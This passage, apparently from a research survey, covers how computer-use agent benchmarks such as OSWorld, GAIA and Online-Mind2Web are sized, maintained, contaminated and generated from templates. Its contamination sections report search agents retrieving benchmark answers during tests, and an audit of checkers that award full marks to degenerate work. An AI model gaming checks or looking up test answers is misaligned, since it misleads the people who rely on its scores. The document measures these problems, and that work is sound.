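The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. WebArena, which tests agents on self-hosted websites, has 812 tasks, but Xie and colleagues note that these come from 241 templates. An agent that fails one instance of a template will often fail the others for the same reason. If each template has $m$ instances, and $r$ is the correlation between the results of two instances, then the $n$ tasks carry as much information as

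$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent tasks. WebArena has about 3.4 instances per template. With a correlation of 0.5, its 812 tasks are worth about 370, and if instances of a template always passed or failed together, they would be worth 241.

The effect is much stronger when a few templates produce most of a benchmark. WorkArena makes about 23,000 instances from 29 templates. At the same correlation of 0.5, those instances would be equivalent to only 58 independent tasks, fewer than OSWorld 2.0 has. The 0.5 is an illustration, but even at 0.1 the instances would be equivalent to fewer than 300 independent tasks.

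Tasks on the same website can be related even when they come from different templates. For example, an agent that can't operate a shop's date picker will fail every task that needs it.

Miller measured how related questions affect the standard error, using tests that ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages. On one reading test, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent, so the test provided only about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions would. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines understate standard errors by 40 to 60%.

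### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

It takes fewer tasks to compare two agents than their separate standard errors suggest, provided that both attempt the same ones. Some tasks are hard for both agents and others are easy for both, and this shared difficulty cancels out when one subtracts the results task by task. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

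where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two agents' results.

In the first OSWorld 2.0 results, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 18.2%, a gap of 2.4 points that could easily be chance. The standard error of the difference would be 5.4 points if the agents had attempted separate sets of 108 tasks, and is 3.8 points if they attempted the same tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.5. For a 2.4-point gap to reach the usual 95% threshold, the benchmark would need about 2,100 tasks with separate sets, or about 1,050 with shared tasks and the same correlation. A higher correlation would reduce the number further.

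### Can a few well-chosen tasks replace many?

A benchmark used only to rank agents can contain many unnecessary tasks. A task that every agent passes or every agent fails has no effect on the order. Ndzomga therefore kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, and checked whether these would rank a new agent correctly. For GAIA, 82 of 165 questions gave a rank correlation of 0.96 with the full set, where 1 means an identical order. For Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, 95 of 300 tasks gave 0.94.

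The choice of tasks affects the correlation, which was as low as 0.54 for random subsets of Online-Mind2Web of about the same size. The subsets also predicted agents' actual scores less accurately than their ranks, especially when an agent's surrounding software differed from that of the agents used to choose the tasks.

This method saves the cost of running agents but does little to reduce the cost of writing tasks. Nobody knows which tasks will fall in the middle band until several agents have tried the full set, and Ndzomga estimates that the method needs five to ten agents before it becomes reliable. When agents improve suddenly, the middle band moves and someone has to choose the tasks again.

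Aggarwal and colleagues used a different method, which picks tasks whose pattern of successes and failures across agents resembles that of the whole benchmark. They looked for the smallest subset that kept a rank correlation of at least 0.95:

| Benchmark | Tasks available | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 295 | 50 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 63 | 52 |
| CUA-World | 143 | 26 |
| MyPCBench | 184 | 38 |

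The subset has between 26 and 52 tasks for all four benchmarks, so a few dozen well-chosen tasks seem to be enough to put a varied group of agents in roughly the right order. The subset's share of the benchmark ranges from 17% for OSWorld to 83% for OSWorld 2.0, which has few tasks to spare.

A high rank correlation across the whole group of agents is little help in judging which of two leading agents is better. The agents' scores on the OSWorld subset range from below 35% to above 90%, so most pairs are easy to order. Near the top, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% with low reasoning effort and 91.6% at its highest setting, a difference of less than half a task out of 50.

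Ndzomga argues that rankings are more trustworthy than absolute scores, because a bias that shifts every agent's score by the same amount doesn't change their order. But missing tasks may bias some agents' scores more than others. If CoAct-1 ranks higher on OSWorld than it would on users' own requests, a subset of OSWorld's tasks that produces the same ranking will contain the same error.

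## What does it take to keep a hand-written task set working?

OSWorld needed a large round of repairs, which its makers finished fifteen months after its release, and other benchmarks have needed similar repairs. A finished task can give wrong results because something it depends on has changed, because its checker scores the work incorrectly, or because the task was never possible.

### How tasks go wrong

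XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) lists website changes that broke OSWorld tasks. For example, speedtest.net removed the CSV export of results that one task relied on, and the car rental company Budget started showing a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. A redesign can also break just the checker. The checker for a task about finding a cheap hotel on TripAdvisor looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so Epoch AI warns that a new layout would make the task unsolvable.

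Other checkers were wrong from the start. One instruction calls for rental cars at Boston's airport "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", but the checker also requires noon pickup and return times, which are not in the instruction. In another task, the agent must zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet, and the checker accepts any smaller zoom level, even an unreadable 10%. For a third, Epoch AI calculated 25.27, but the reference answer is 24.93.

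Some tasks were never possible. Dong and colleagues found that one OSWorld task required reporting the battery level, but the virtual machine has no battery data to read. XLANG Lab also mistakenly marked a request to customise the VS Code background as impossible, but agents then did it with an extension.

A few faults depend on the machine. One task asks the agent to paste a screenshot "where my cursor is", and the setup positions the cursor by pressing the down key eight times. If the word processor is still loading when this happens, the cursor ends up in the wrong place.

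A team has to correct a bad checker or remove an impossible task only once, but tasks that depend on websites need repairs for as long as people use the benchmark, because the websites keep changing.

### Repairing OSWorld

About ten people worked for roughly two months on more than 300 reported problems before XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. Many reports came from companies that test their own agents on the benchmark, including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. The lab had already spent hundreds of hours maintaining the benchmark since its first release. It concluded that reliable scoring "consumes more human resources than we imagined".

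| Problem | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A site changes its pages | The checker reads page code that no longer exists | Check the web address instead |
| A site blocks agents | The ticket seller SeatGeek | Use a proxy or a similar site, here Ticketek |
| Dates run out | No bookings available in the next four months | Extend the window to eight months or more |
| The instruction is unclear | "Download an image" may or may not mean from within GIMP | Add a limit, such as using only built-in features |
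| The checker is too strict | The blank line between two double-spaced paragraphs | Accept either spacing |
| The setup runs too early | The cursor task above | Wait until the file is open |

The lab gives no total in hours. Ten people working full-time for two months would put in about 3,200 hours, nearly twice what it took to write the benchmark. Most of the people the lab thanks for the fixes are students, so the true total may be closer to half that. Even then, each problem would have taken about five hours, as long as writing a new OSWorld task. The two months may also include some of the work of moving the benchmark to Amazon's cloud, in which case the repairs took less time.

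After these repairs, Epoch AI reviewed every task and judged that about 10% still had serious errors, a rate it considers normal for AI benchmarks. Another 10% or so relied on live data from the internet. The lab had also changed about 10% of the instructions again since July.

### Replacing Mind2Web's tasks

Mind2Web uses saved copies of web pages, but the live websites keep changing. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, wanted to test agents on the live sites, so they checked 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were either invalid or had a recorded demonstration that no longer matched the site. Fewer than 47% were impossible, since an agent can often still finish a task by a different route from the recorded one.

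The Online-Mind2Web benchmark has 300 tasks on 136 websites. It keeps 167 of the original Mind2Web tasks, rewrites 24 and takes 34 from an earlier live adaptation. Its creators wrote the other 75.

The new tasks began to expire too. According to the log on the *Online-Mind2Web* dataset page, the team replaced 36 tasks on 3 November 2025 because they no longer worked or the site had a CAPTCHA. It replaced ten more by 2 January 2026. The team tries to replace each task with one on the same website with a similar number of steps, so scores stay comparable.

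That rule has a drawback, because a site that has broken one task is probably more likely to break another. Of the six tasks the team updated in April 2025, three appear again on the November list, compared with 36 of 300 overall, though six tasks are too few to prove much. Moving a task to a more stable site would save work but make the benchmark less like the web that people use.

### How many recorded failures are wrong?

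Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 public recordings of attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures, to estimate how often the benchmark was at fault. Two language models judged every recording, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then independently judged 104 of the recordings, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or its cause.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Checker rejected correct work | Broken task | Unclear |
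|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 5 (3.3%) |

Overall, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, with a 95% range of 10.4% to 22.0%. In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was still marked as failing. AssistantBench's broken tasks involved CAPTCHAs and search engines that no longer worked. The OSWorld recordings came from the repaired version, yet 10 of its 57 failure verdicts were wrong.

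WorkArena had no wrong verdicts in 24 recordings, but the sample is small enough that its true error rate could still be as high as 14%. Its tasks come from a small number of templates, so its makers had fewer checkers to get right.

The judgments are uncertain. The two human groups agreed on 86% of the 104 recordings, which were chosen to include the hard cases. The share of wrong verdicts in that set ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on which group or model did the judging.

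How much would these errors change a score? Suppose that 10.7% of any agent's recorded failures are really successes, and that all its recorded successes are real. An agent with a score of $s$ then has a true success rate of

$$s' = s + 0.107(1-s)$$

An agent scored at 20% would rise by 8.6 points to 28.6%, and one scored at 80% would rise by 2.1 points to 82.1%.

This assumption is unlikely to hold for two agents on the same benchmark, because it implies that the checkers reject 30% of the weaker agent's correct work but less than 3% of the stronger agent's. It seems more natural to assume that they reject the same share $q$ of each agent's correct work, which gives $s' = s/(1-q)$. If $q$ is 5%, the weaker agent's score rises by 1.1 points and the stronger agent's by 4.2.

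Under this second assumption, about 1% of the weaker agent's recorded failures are wrong, compared with 21% of the stronger agent's. The benchmark's faults therefore matter more as agents improve, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists a best verified score of 90.2% on the repaired OSWorld as of July 2026. Dong and colleagues pooled several agents and benchmarks, so we can't tell from their 10.7% figure which assumption is closer to the truth.

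They also looked only at failures, and wrong passes would lower the corrected scores. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit for both kinds of error. In DeepSWE, a set of coding tasks with hand-written checks, the checks for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a reference solution with one piece removed. In Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 tasks had at least one defect that the auditors confirmed by running the checker. One checker compares only totals, so it gives full marks to a program that assigns every transaction to an "unknown customer". The auditors searched for work that would fool the checkers, so these counts are weak evidence of how often agents get credit for such work.

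### Live sites or copies?

A team can avoid much of the drift by not using live websites, but each alternative has its own costs.

Tasks on live sites are closest to what users need, but many have no fixed answer, so someone has to judge each attempt. When Xue and colleagues tested six agents, at least two people labelled every attempt and a third settled disagreements. That is at least 600 judgments per agent. OSU NLP, the group that runs the leaderboard, has since outsourced human review and refers submitters to a price list. It also offers a model judge that agrees with people about 85% of the time.

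Saved pages are stable and easy to maintain, but they are incomplete, so an agent can do little except follow the recorded route. Self-hosted sites let it explore and make mistakes, and the team can reset everything afterwards. *OSWorld 2.0* uses 31 self-hosted sites to avoid layouts that change, blocks on automated visitors and histories that nobody could reproduce. Copying a modern website in full is very hard, which limits how many sites a benchmark can include. Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites, covers more than four times as many as *OSWorld 2.0*.

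Yuan said in her talk on *OSWorld 2.0* that the team had released the code for all 31 sites, so other researchers can write new tasks for an existing site without building a new one.

Copies age differently because they stay the same while the real service changes. A 2026 copy of an email service may look quite different from the real one by 2029. The score would still be reproducible, but it would measure how well agents use old software. Somebody also has to keep the copy running.

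Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, ran into problems with both kinds of site. They took tasks from Odysseys, which has 200 tasks on live websites, and REAL, which has 112 tasks on replicas of 11 websites. They kept 74 tasks and dropped 20:

- 12 live-web tasks, because the site blocked automated access or did not load
- 3 tasks on a replica called Omnizon, because its server was unreachable from the team's network
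- 2 tasks that consisted only of navigation
- 2 duplicates
- 1 task that required watching a video

So 15 of the 20 tasks failed because of the environment. Odysseys came out in April 2026, only about six months before *PersonaCUABench*. If these 94 tasks were all the candidates, more than a fifth of the live tasks were unusable. Some of the sites may have blocked this kind of software from the start, so the figure may not reflect decay alone.

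Li and colleagues found problems with the checkers for the tasks they kept. Simulated users rewrote the instructions in their own words, and some asked to see a draft before the agent sent or bought anything. When the agent stopped as requested, the original checker scored this as a failure. Such stops made up 11.2% of the cases in which a rewritten request scored lower than the original. A team that edits a task's instruction may therefore have to edit the task's checker too.

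### What upkeep costs each year

Let $N$ be the number of tasks, $f$ the share that breaks each month, $r$ the hours needed to repair or replace one, and $c$ the hours per month spent checking that one still works. If nobody repairs anything, $N(1-f)^t$ tasks still work after $t$ months. If the team repairs tasks as they break, the yearly bill in hours is

$$B = 12N(fr + c)$$

Online-Mind2Web's log gives a rough value for $f$. The team replaced 36 of 300 tasks after about seven months, or 1.8% a month, and ten more over the next two months, or 1.7% a month. The original Mind2Web lost 47% over about 22 months, or 2.8% a month, but that includes tasks that agents could still complete even though the route was outdated.

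At 1.8% a month, an unrepaired set loses about a fifth of its tasks in a year and half of them in just over three years. The next table assumes that each task takes ten minutes a month to check. It also assumes that a repair takes two hours for Online-Mind2Web, which doesn't need a grading program for each task, and five hours for the others. These times are guesses based on how much work new tasks take.

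| Task set | Tasks on live sites | Repairs per year | Hours of repair | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, live-data tasks only | 36 | 8 | 39 | 72 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 65 | 130 | 600 |
| A hypothetical large set | 6,000 | 1,300 | 6,500 | 12,000 |

Finding the broken tasks takes more work than fixing them, even if each check takes only ten minutes. Online-Mind2Web avoids most of this work by relying on users to report problems, but reports can come late. Just before the November repair, up to 12% of its tasks were broken, so the maximum score for an agent that could pass none of them could have been as low as 88%. XLANG Lab found that most people who notice a fault have little reason to report it, and recommends automatic monitoring instead, which would reduce $c$ but not $r$.

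Maintenance work grows in proportion to the number of tasks and recurs every year. A team could use a program to write 6,000 tasks on live sites and still need about ten full-time people to maintain them, unless a program also did most of the checking and repairs. This limit applies equally to hand-written and generated tasks. Self-hosted sites have a much lower $f$, so a large benchmark is easier to maintain on them once somebody has built the sites.

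### Why repairs break comparisons

If an agent fails all 36 of Online-Mind2Web's broken tasks and then passes 60% of their replacements, its score rises by 7.2 points although the agent is no better. With 300 tasks, the standard error of a score near 60% is 2.8 points, so readers could easily mistake the increase for progress.

XLANG Lab tried to limit this problem in OSWorld by changing mostly checkers and leaving instructions alone where it could. Epoch AI, however, reports that the July 2025 update changed most instructions. A fairer checker can also raise scores even if the instruction stays the same. Epoch AI therefore warns that some of the apparent improvement over time may come from the repairs.

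Even leaving out the eight Google Drive tasks that Xie and colleagues make optional can change an agent's score. An agent that scores 80% without them would score 78.3% on the full set if it failed all eight.

OSWorld 2.0 was released on 24 June 2026 and needed a new version by 8 August. Its team had looked before launch for checkers that would reject good work or accept bad work. For example, a checker that tests only the stops on a map would accept a driving route when the user asked for a walking route. Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard for the benchmark, reports that the two releases differ in both tasks and grading.

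The partial scores that Anthropic published for two existing models were higher on the August release. Claude Opus 5 rose from 70.6% in the earlier results that Steel.dev lists to 75.4%, according to Vellum. Claude Fable 5 rose from 66.1% to 72.9%, so the gap between the two shrank from 4.5 points to 2.5. The model names had not changed, so the differences presumably come from the tasks, the grading or the way Anthropic ran the test. OpenAI's scores on the August release cover only the tasks that work offline, which further complicates comparison.

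Sources can report conflicting scores for the same model. Steel.dev and Vellum both give Claude Fable 5.1 a binary score of 41.7% and a partial score of 77.9%. The report on Yuan's talk gives a binary score above 45% and a partial score only "above 60%".

The most reliable remedy is to run the old agents again on the new version. XLANG Lab did this for OSWorld-Verified and set up a public platform for later tests, partly because some people had been changing tasks in their own copies to get higher scores. Reruns are expensive for long tasks. Steel.dev lists prices for seven of the first OSWorld 2.0 runs, and they total about $12,000. Someone also has to keep doing the reruns, and Princeton's team has stopped adding new models to its separate leaderboard for *Online Mind2Web* while it works on measuring reliability.

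Comparing agents only on tasks that did not change takes less work. After the November repair, Online-Mind2Web still had 264 of its 300 tasks, enough to keep the standard error within about 7% of its earlier value. This method requires results for each task, which OSU NLP publishes. The remaining tasks probably come disproportionately from stable websites that allow automated visitors, so the comparison is fair to both agents but covers less of the web.

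Dong and colleagues recommend giving tasks, environments and checkers a shared version number, so that a score always refers to one fixed set. This works well for virtual machines and self-hosted sites. On live sites, the version number can identify only the tasks and checkers a team used, because nobody can run a new agent on last year's version of a site such as TripAdvisor.

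## How do published tasks leak, and how fast do agents outgrow them?

Even a benchmark with no faults can stop being useful once the best agents score so high that it no longer separates them. Scores can rise for three reasons. The first is contamination, where an agent was exposed to the test tasks or their answers, in training or during the test. The second is tuning, where developers fitted the agent to a known style of task without showing it the test tasks themselves, for example by training it on thousands of other LibreOffice exercises. The third is real improvement at the kind of work the benchmark represents.

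New tasks can separate the three, provided that people find them no harder than the old ones:

| Cause of a high score | New tasks in the same style | New tasks in a different style |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Score falls | Score falls |
| Tuning | Score holds | Score falls |
| Real improvement | Score holds | Score holds |

In practice the causes mix, and few studies have run both comparisons.

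### Tasks and answers in the training data

Developers train language models on much of the public internet, which includes published benchmarks. Dong and colleagues add that a benchmark's instructions and reference files can also end up in the data used for later tuning. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, so they look for indirect signs of leakage.

One way to check for leaks is to take away tools the agent should need. *ReplicationBench* (2025) asks agents to reproduce results from astrophysics papers. Without tools for running code, models had to guess and got under 9% of the answers right. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a similar test with six models on four benchmarks, including GAIA. With no tools and four attempts per question, every model answered at least 20.4% of each benchmark correctly. Some of GAIA's easier questions need no tools by design, so the GAIA result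 does not prove a leak.

Another way to check for memorisation is to compare an agent's work with the published solution. *DDBench* (2026) tests agents on real software bugs that already have public fixes. Of 204 successful repairs, 44 shared no line with the published fix and 53 closely resembled it. The researchers reviewed those 53 by hand and found no strong evidence of memorisation. By contrast, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding tasks, found that models from three companies reproduced exact fixes, according to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026).

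Memorised answers probably help less on OSWorld, because the agent has to produce the right file or setting. Remembering which steps to take in the software, or a detail that the checker tests, could still help. Epoch AI rates OSWorld's contamination risk as "medium".

### Repeated use of a public set

Developers can fit an agent to a test set without training on it, by trying many versions and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of an agent on GAIA's 165 public questions, and every version has a true success rate of 80%. Each score has a standard error of 3.1 points. If the versions' results have a correlation of 0.5, the best of the 20 will score about 84% on average.

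The companies that reported OSWorld's faults also got to know its tasks well while testing their own agents on them. Nobody seems to have measured how much this raised the agents' scores.

### Answers found during the test

An agent with web access may find the test's answers while taking it. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three sets of questions. They flagged every question for which an agent retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. These made up about 3.4% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, and about 1% of SimpleQA, which asks for short facts.

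The researchers then blocked Hugging Face and ran the flagged questions again, and accuracy on them fell by about 15 points. If $\ell$ is the share of questions that leak and $g$ is the average gain on each, the leak raises the overall score by

$$\Delta = \ell \cdot g$$

For Humanity's Last Exam, that is 0.034 × 15, or about half a point. Han and colleagues note that one point can change the ranking on that test. Blocking one website also leaves copies on other sites available. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages older than each benchmark, scores on both of these sets were lower than with an unrestricted search.

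Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked the content of the pages as well as their addresses. Their main agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered questions from six medical benchmarks. It found the answers to about 1% of the questions in MedXpertQA but 24% of those in MedMCQA, an older set based on Indian entrance exams. Exam-preparation websites have widely copied such questions.

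The agent scored 87.3% on the whole of MedMCQA, and its results imply a score of about 85% on the questions whose answers it did not find. If those questions were as hard as the rest, the leak added only a little over two points to the overall score.

The paper reports score inflation of up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This seems too high to be explained by leaked answers alone, because the agent found the answers to only three of those questions, which could add at most two points. The 4% figure appears to come from comparing the score on all the questions with the score on those for which no suspicious web address turned up, which may have been harder.

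Frequent leaks can also have little effect on a score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical set, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

OSWorld 2.0 could have a similar problem. Yuan said in her talk on *OSWorld 2.0* that the team had published all the task code, the evaluation code and a set of recorded attempts. Agents running the full benchmark can reach this material on the open web. OpenAI and Anthropic now report results on the tasks that work offline, where agents can't look it up. Nobody can completely prevent such lookups on live websites, because looking things up is part of the skill being tested.

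### When an agent already knows the answer

The first comparison in the table above comes from *LiveBrowseComp*, which tested whether high scores on BrowseComp, a set of difficult search questions, showed skill at searching. People wrote 335 new questions in the same style, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2% on these. With search, all 11 models scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. A separate group of people solved 30% of the old questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions were not harder for people.

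Contamination could explain the fall, but the paper favours a broader explanation. A model that has never seen a BrowseComp question may still know enough to guess the answer, and then use the web to confirm its guess. More than half of the models' search queries came from their own ideas rather than from pages they had found. Knowing more is a real improvement, but it doesn't make a model better at searching, so the fixed set had come to measure something other than what its makers intended.

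OpenAI also compared old and new tasks on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, because it worried that exposure to past software vulnerabilities had affected scores. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 100% on the original test and 39.0% on a version built from the previous three months' vulnerabilities. The older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Without a human comparison like LiveBrowseComp's, we can't tell how much of each drop is due to exposure and how much to harder tasks.

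### How GAIA's defences held up

Mialon and colleagues designed GAIA to resist memorisation. They published all 466 questions but withheld the answers to 300. They also ruled out answers that appear online in plain text, so that an agent would have to combine several sources or do a calculation.

The plain-text rule became less effective as soon as the team published the other answers. Bing indexed the dataset's page and showed some of them in its results, so the maintainers put the dataset behind an access gate. Withholding answers is safer than publishing them, but withholding the questions would protect the benchmark more. People answered 92% of GAIA's questions correctly, so anyone who has the questions can work out most of the answers.

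Mialon and colleagues also hoped that readers could check an agent's reasoning for signs of a memorised answer. However, submissions to GAIA's leaderboard need only the question's label and the final answer, and including the reasoning is optional.

GAIA's maintainers have closed their leaderboard's ranking for the public questions because "it was no longer informative". Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark*, a separate leaderboard, still uses 165 public questions. For the questions whose answers are withheld, GAIA's maintainers list a June 2026 score of 93.36% by a system that combines four models. It scored 97.85%, 91.82% and 87.76% on difficulty levels 1, 2 and 3. GPT-4 with plugins scored 15% in November 2023.

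That system missed only about 20 of the questions whose answers are withheld, so there is little room left to show improvement, whatever caused the rise. Withholding the answers makes simple copying less likely, but developers could still tune their systems to the test because they have had the questions for more than two years and can submit again after each change.

New questions have been harder to supply than Mialon and colleagues suggested. GAIA's questions originally took 2 to 2.7 hours each, and at that rate replacing the 300 withheld ones would take 600 to 800 hours. The leaderboard still uses the original set. GAIA's successor, Gaia2, moves the agent from the open web into a simulated environment, but people still wrote its underlying scenarios. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* lists seven test settings, including ambiguity, timing and work with other agents.

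### How fast scores rose on OSWorld

OSWorld's best score was 12.24% in April 2024. *OSWorld 2.0* reports a best score of 83.5% for mid-2026, and the official results for August 2026, as reproduced by Yutori, listed a system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2%. Repairs to the benchmark make the 2024 score hard to compare with the later ones, but they can't explain most of a rise of more than 70 points.

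An agent that scores 90.2% fails about 35 of the 361 tasks that most researchers use. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks, or roughly the same number, had serious errors. These may not be the same tasks, but the remaining failures may now be due as much to errors in the benchmark as to the agent's limits. Yuan called the benchmark "nearly saturated". According to Epoch AI, saturation would mean that a model can do simple, realistic jobs in popular open-source programs on Linux, such as adding page numbers to a document.

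Top scores on OSWorld 2.0 left more room for improvement. The benchmark has two scores, a binary score for tasks completed in full and a partial score for the average share of checkpoint credit earned. The newest figures on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own pages are all partial scores on the offline tasks. OpenAI gives one for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares several models on a later release called OSWorld 2.1.

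| Release | Tasks | Measure | Agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, June 2026 | All 108 | Binary | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% |
| Original, June 2026 | All 108 | Partial | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% |
| 8 August 2026 | Offline only | Partial | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Offline only | Partial | GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Offline only | Partial | Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% |
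| OSWorld 2.1 | Offline only | Partial | Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Offline only | Partial | Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |

The rows cover different benchmark releases, so they do not form a single curve. The model listed as GPT-6 Astra scored 6.9 points higher on OSWorld 2.1 than on the August release. It is safer to compare scores within OSWorld 2.1, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 83.5% and its successor scored 89.3%.

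A partial score of 89.3% does not mean that the agent finishes 89.3% of the tasks. If $b$ is the binary score and $u$ is the average credit on unfinished tasks, the partial score is

$$s = b + (1-b)u$$

Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, keeps an *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard that reports both binary and partial scores. Claude Opus 5 leads it with a binary score of 44.33% and a partial score of 77.67%, so $u$, its average credit on unfinished tasks, is about 60%. If Claude Fable 5.2 averaged the same credit on its unfinished tasks, that would mean it completes about 73% of the offline tasks. If it averaged 80%, that would mean it completes fewer than half. Agents may therefore be close to the maximum partial score while still having plenty of room to improve on the binary score.

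The binary scores also have problems. Snorkel AI lists two entries for Claude Opus 5 with the same effort setting and tools, one at 44.33% and the other at 31.43%. Neither score corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 108, so the two runs probably left out some tasks, and perhaps different ones.

### Building time and useful life

GAIA took roughly 930 to 1,250 hours of annotation, and scores on it took 31 months to pass 93%. Nine students spent a little over three months on OSWorld, and scores on it reached 90% after 28 months. OSWorld 2.0 took "1+ year, 20+ people", according to Tao Yu (2026) of XLANG Lab. Less than five months after OSWorld 2.0 was released, a company reported a partial score near 90% on a revised version.

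If a benchmark takes $B$ months to build and stays informative for $L$ months, a group that always wants an informative one must have about $B/L$ benchmarks under construction on average. For OSWorld this ratio was roughly 3/28, so one team could have kept up by working about a tenth of the time. If OSWorld 2.0 stays informative for a year after its release, a team of more than 20 people would have to work on successors continuously, and if it lasts six months, two such teams would.

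A successor benchmark can take much less work to build when its environment already exists, though it helps only if its tasks are harder than the old ones. *WebChoreArena* (2025) has 532 tasks on the four websites of the older WebArena, whose tasks no longer measured strong agents precisely. People selected and checked all the new tasks in a little over 300 hours, or about 35 minutes per task.

### What authors can do about leaks

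Many benchmarks combine a public practice set with a private test set (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). If both sets come from the same pool of drafts, the gap between an agent's scores on them roughly measures leakage and tuning. For sets the size of GAIA's and scores near 90%, the standard error of that gap is about 3 points, so a gap of less than about 6 points could easily be due to chance.

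Keeping tasks private makes their errors harder to find. Outside users could report about 300 problems in OSWorld because they had the tasks and the checkers. The owner of a private set must find such faults alone and also run every agent, or trust somebody else to do it. If a company's model runs on the company's own servers, the questions pass through those servers during the test. Dong and colleagues warn that evaluation logs can end up being used in later training.

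An access gate takes little labour, but it is a weaker form of secrecy. Han and colleagues point out that anyone with access can upload a new copy, by accident or on purpose. Authors can also block web addresses during the test. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) did this, then had a model judge examine all 60 runs in case the blocklist was incomplete.

Delayed release is a compromise in which benchmark writers keep new tasks private while they test agents, then publish them for others to inspect. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the argument that tests built after a model's training are the only durable fix, since methods for detecting memorisation remain unreliable. However, each batch starts to age once it is published, so the writers must keep producing new tasks, which can take a lot of work. LiveBrowseComp kept a question only if three people failed to solve it within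 30 minutes. For its 335 questions, this difficulty check comes to at least 500 hours, not counting the time to write them.

Rewriting existing tasks takes less work than writing new ones. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) rewords questions to test for memorization. If a model remembers a question's exact text, its accuracy should drop when the wording changes. This test requires access only to the model, not to its training data. But a reworded question has the same answer, so a model that associates the answer with the question's facts can still recall it.

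Changing a task's answer means changing the task itself. In OSWorld's PDF task, a different web page would require a new setup, reference file and expected filename, which someone would have to test again. Writing a few variants of each task could therefore take as much labour as writing the original benchmark, unless the author wrote each task so that a program could change all its parts together.

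## How can tasks be generated from templates and maps of websites?

A program can change all of a task's parts together only if someone decides in advance which parts can vary and how they depend on one another. In a template, only the blanks can vary. A program can also map a website by recording its pages and the links, buttons and forms that connect them, then build tasks from the map. Both approaches restrict what a task can be. A language model that invents tasks freely is less restricted but has fewer safeguards.

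### From template to checker

Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024), in *AndroidWorld*, wrote 116 templates for 20 apps on a simulated Android phone. One of them asks the agent to send a text message, with blanks for the phone number and the message. The benchmark turns it into a task in four steps:

1. A random generator picks a phone number and a message, for example 555-0147 and "See you at six".
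2. The program puts both into the instruction, which tells the agent to text "See you at six" to 555-0147.
3. It deletes all the text messages on the phone.
4. When the agent has finished, the checker searches the phone's message database for a message with that number and that text.

Deleting the old messages prevents an agent from getting a point for doing nothing, which could happen if an earlier message had the same number and text. The generator starts from a chosen number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same values, so researchers can give several agents identical tasks.

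MiniWoB, from Shi and colleagues, uses the same method on its toy pages. So does its extended version, MiniWoB++, which Liu, Guu and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018). AndroidWorld applies the method to real apps, where checkers are harder to write because the programmer has to find out how each app stores its data.

Templates for questions need extra care. In one, the agent must list the user's events on a certain date. The setup adds the events that form the answer, plus unrelated ones to make the calendar realistic. A rule keeps the unrelated events off that date, because they would otherwise change the right answer. Rawles and colleagues say that making a checker work for every set of values takes "significantly more effort" than generating the values. Six volunteers with programming skills found more than 30 bugs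 in the tasks during development.

A language model can draft new question templates once a programmer has written the code for an app. The drafts often had vague instructions and missing or invented fields, so a person had to review each one. Still, editing a draft could be faster than writing a template from scratch.

### How different are the instances?

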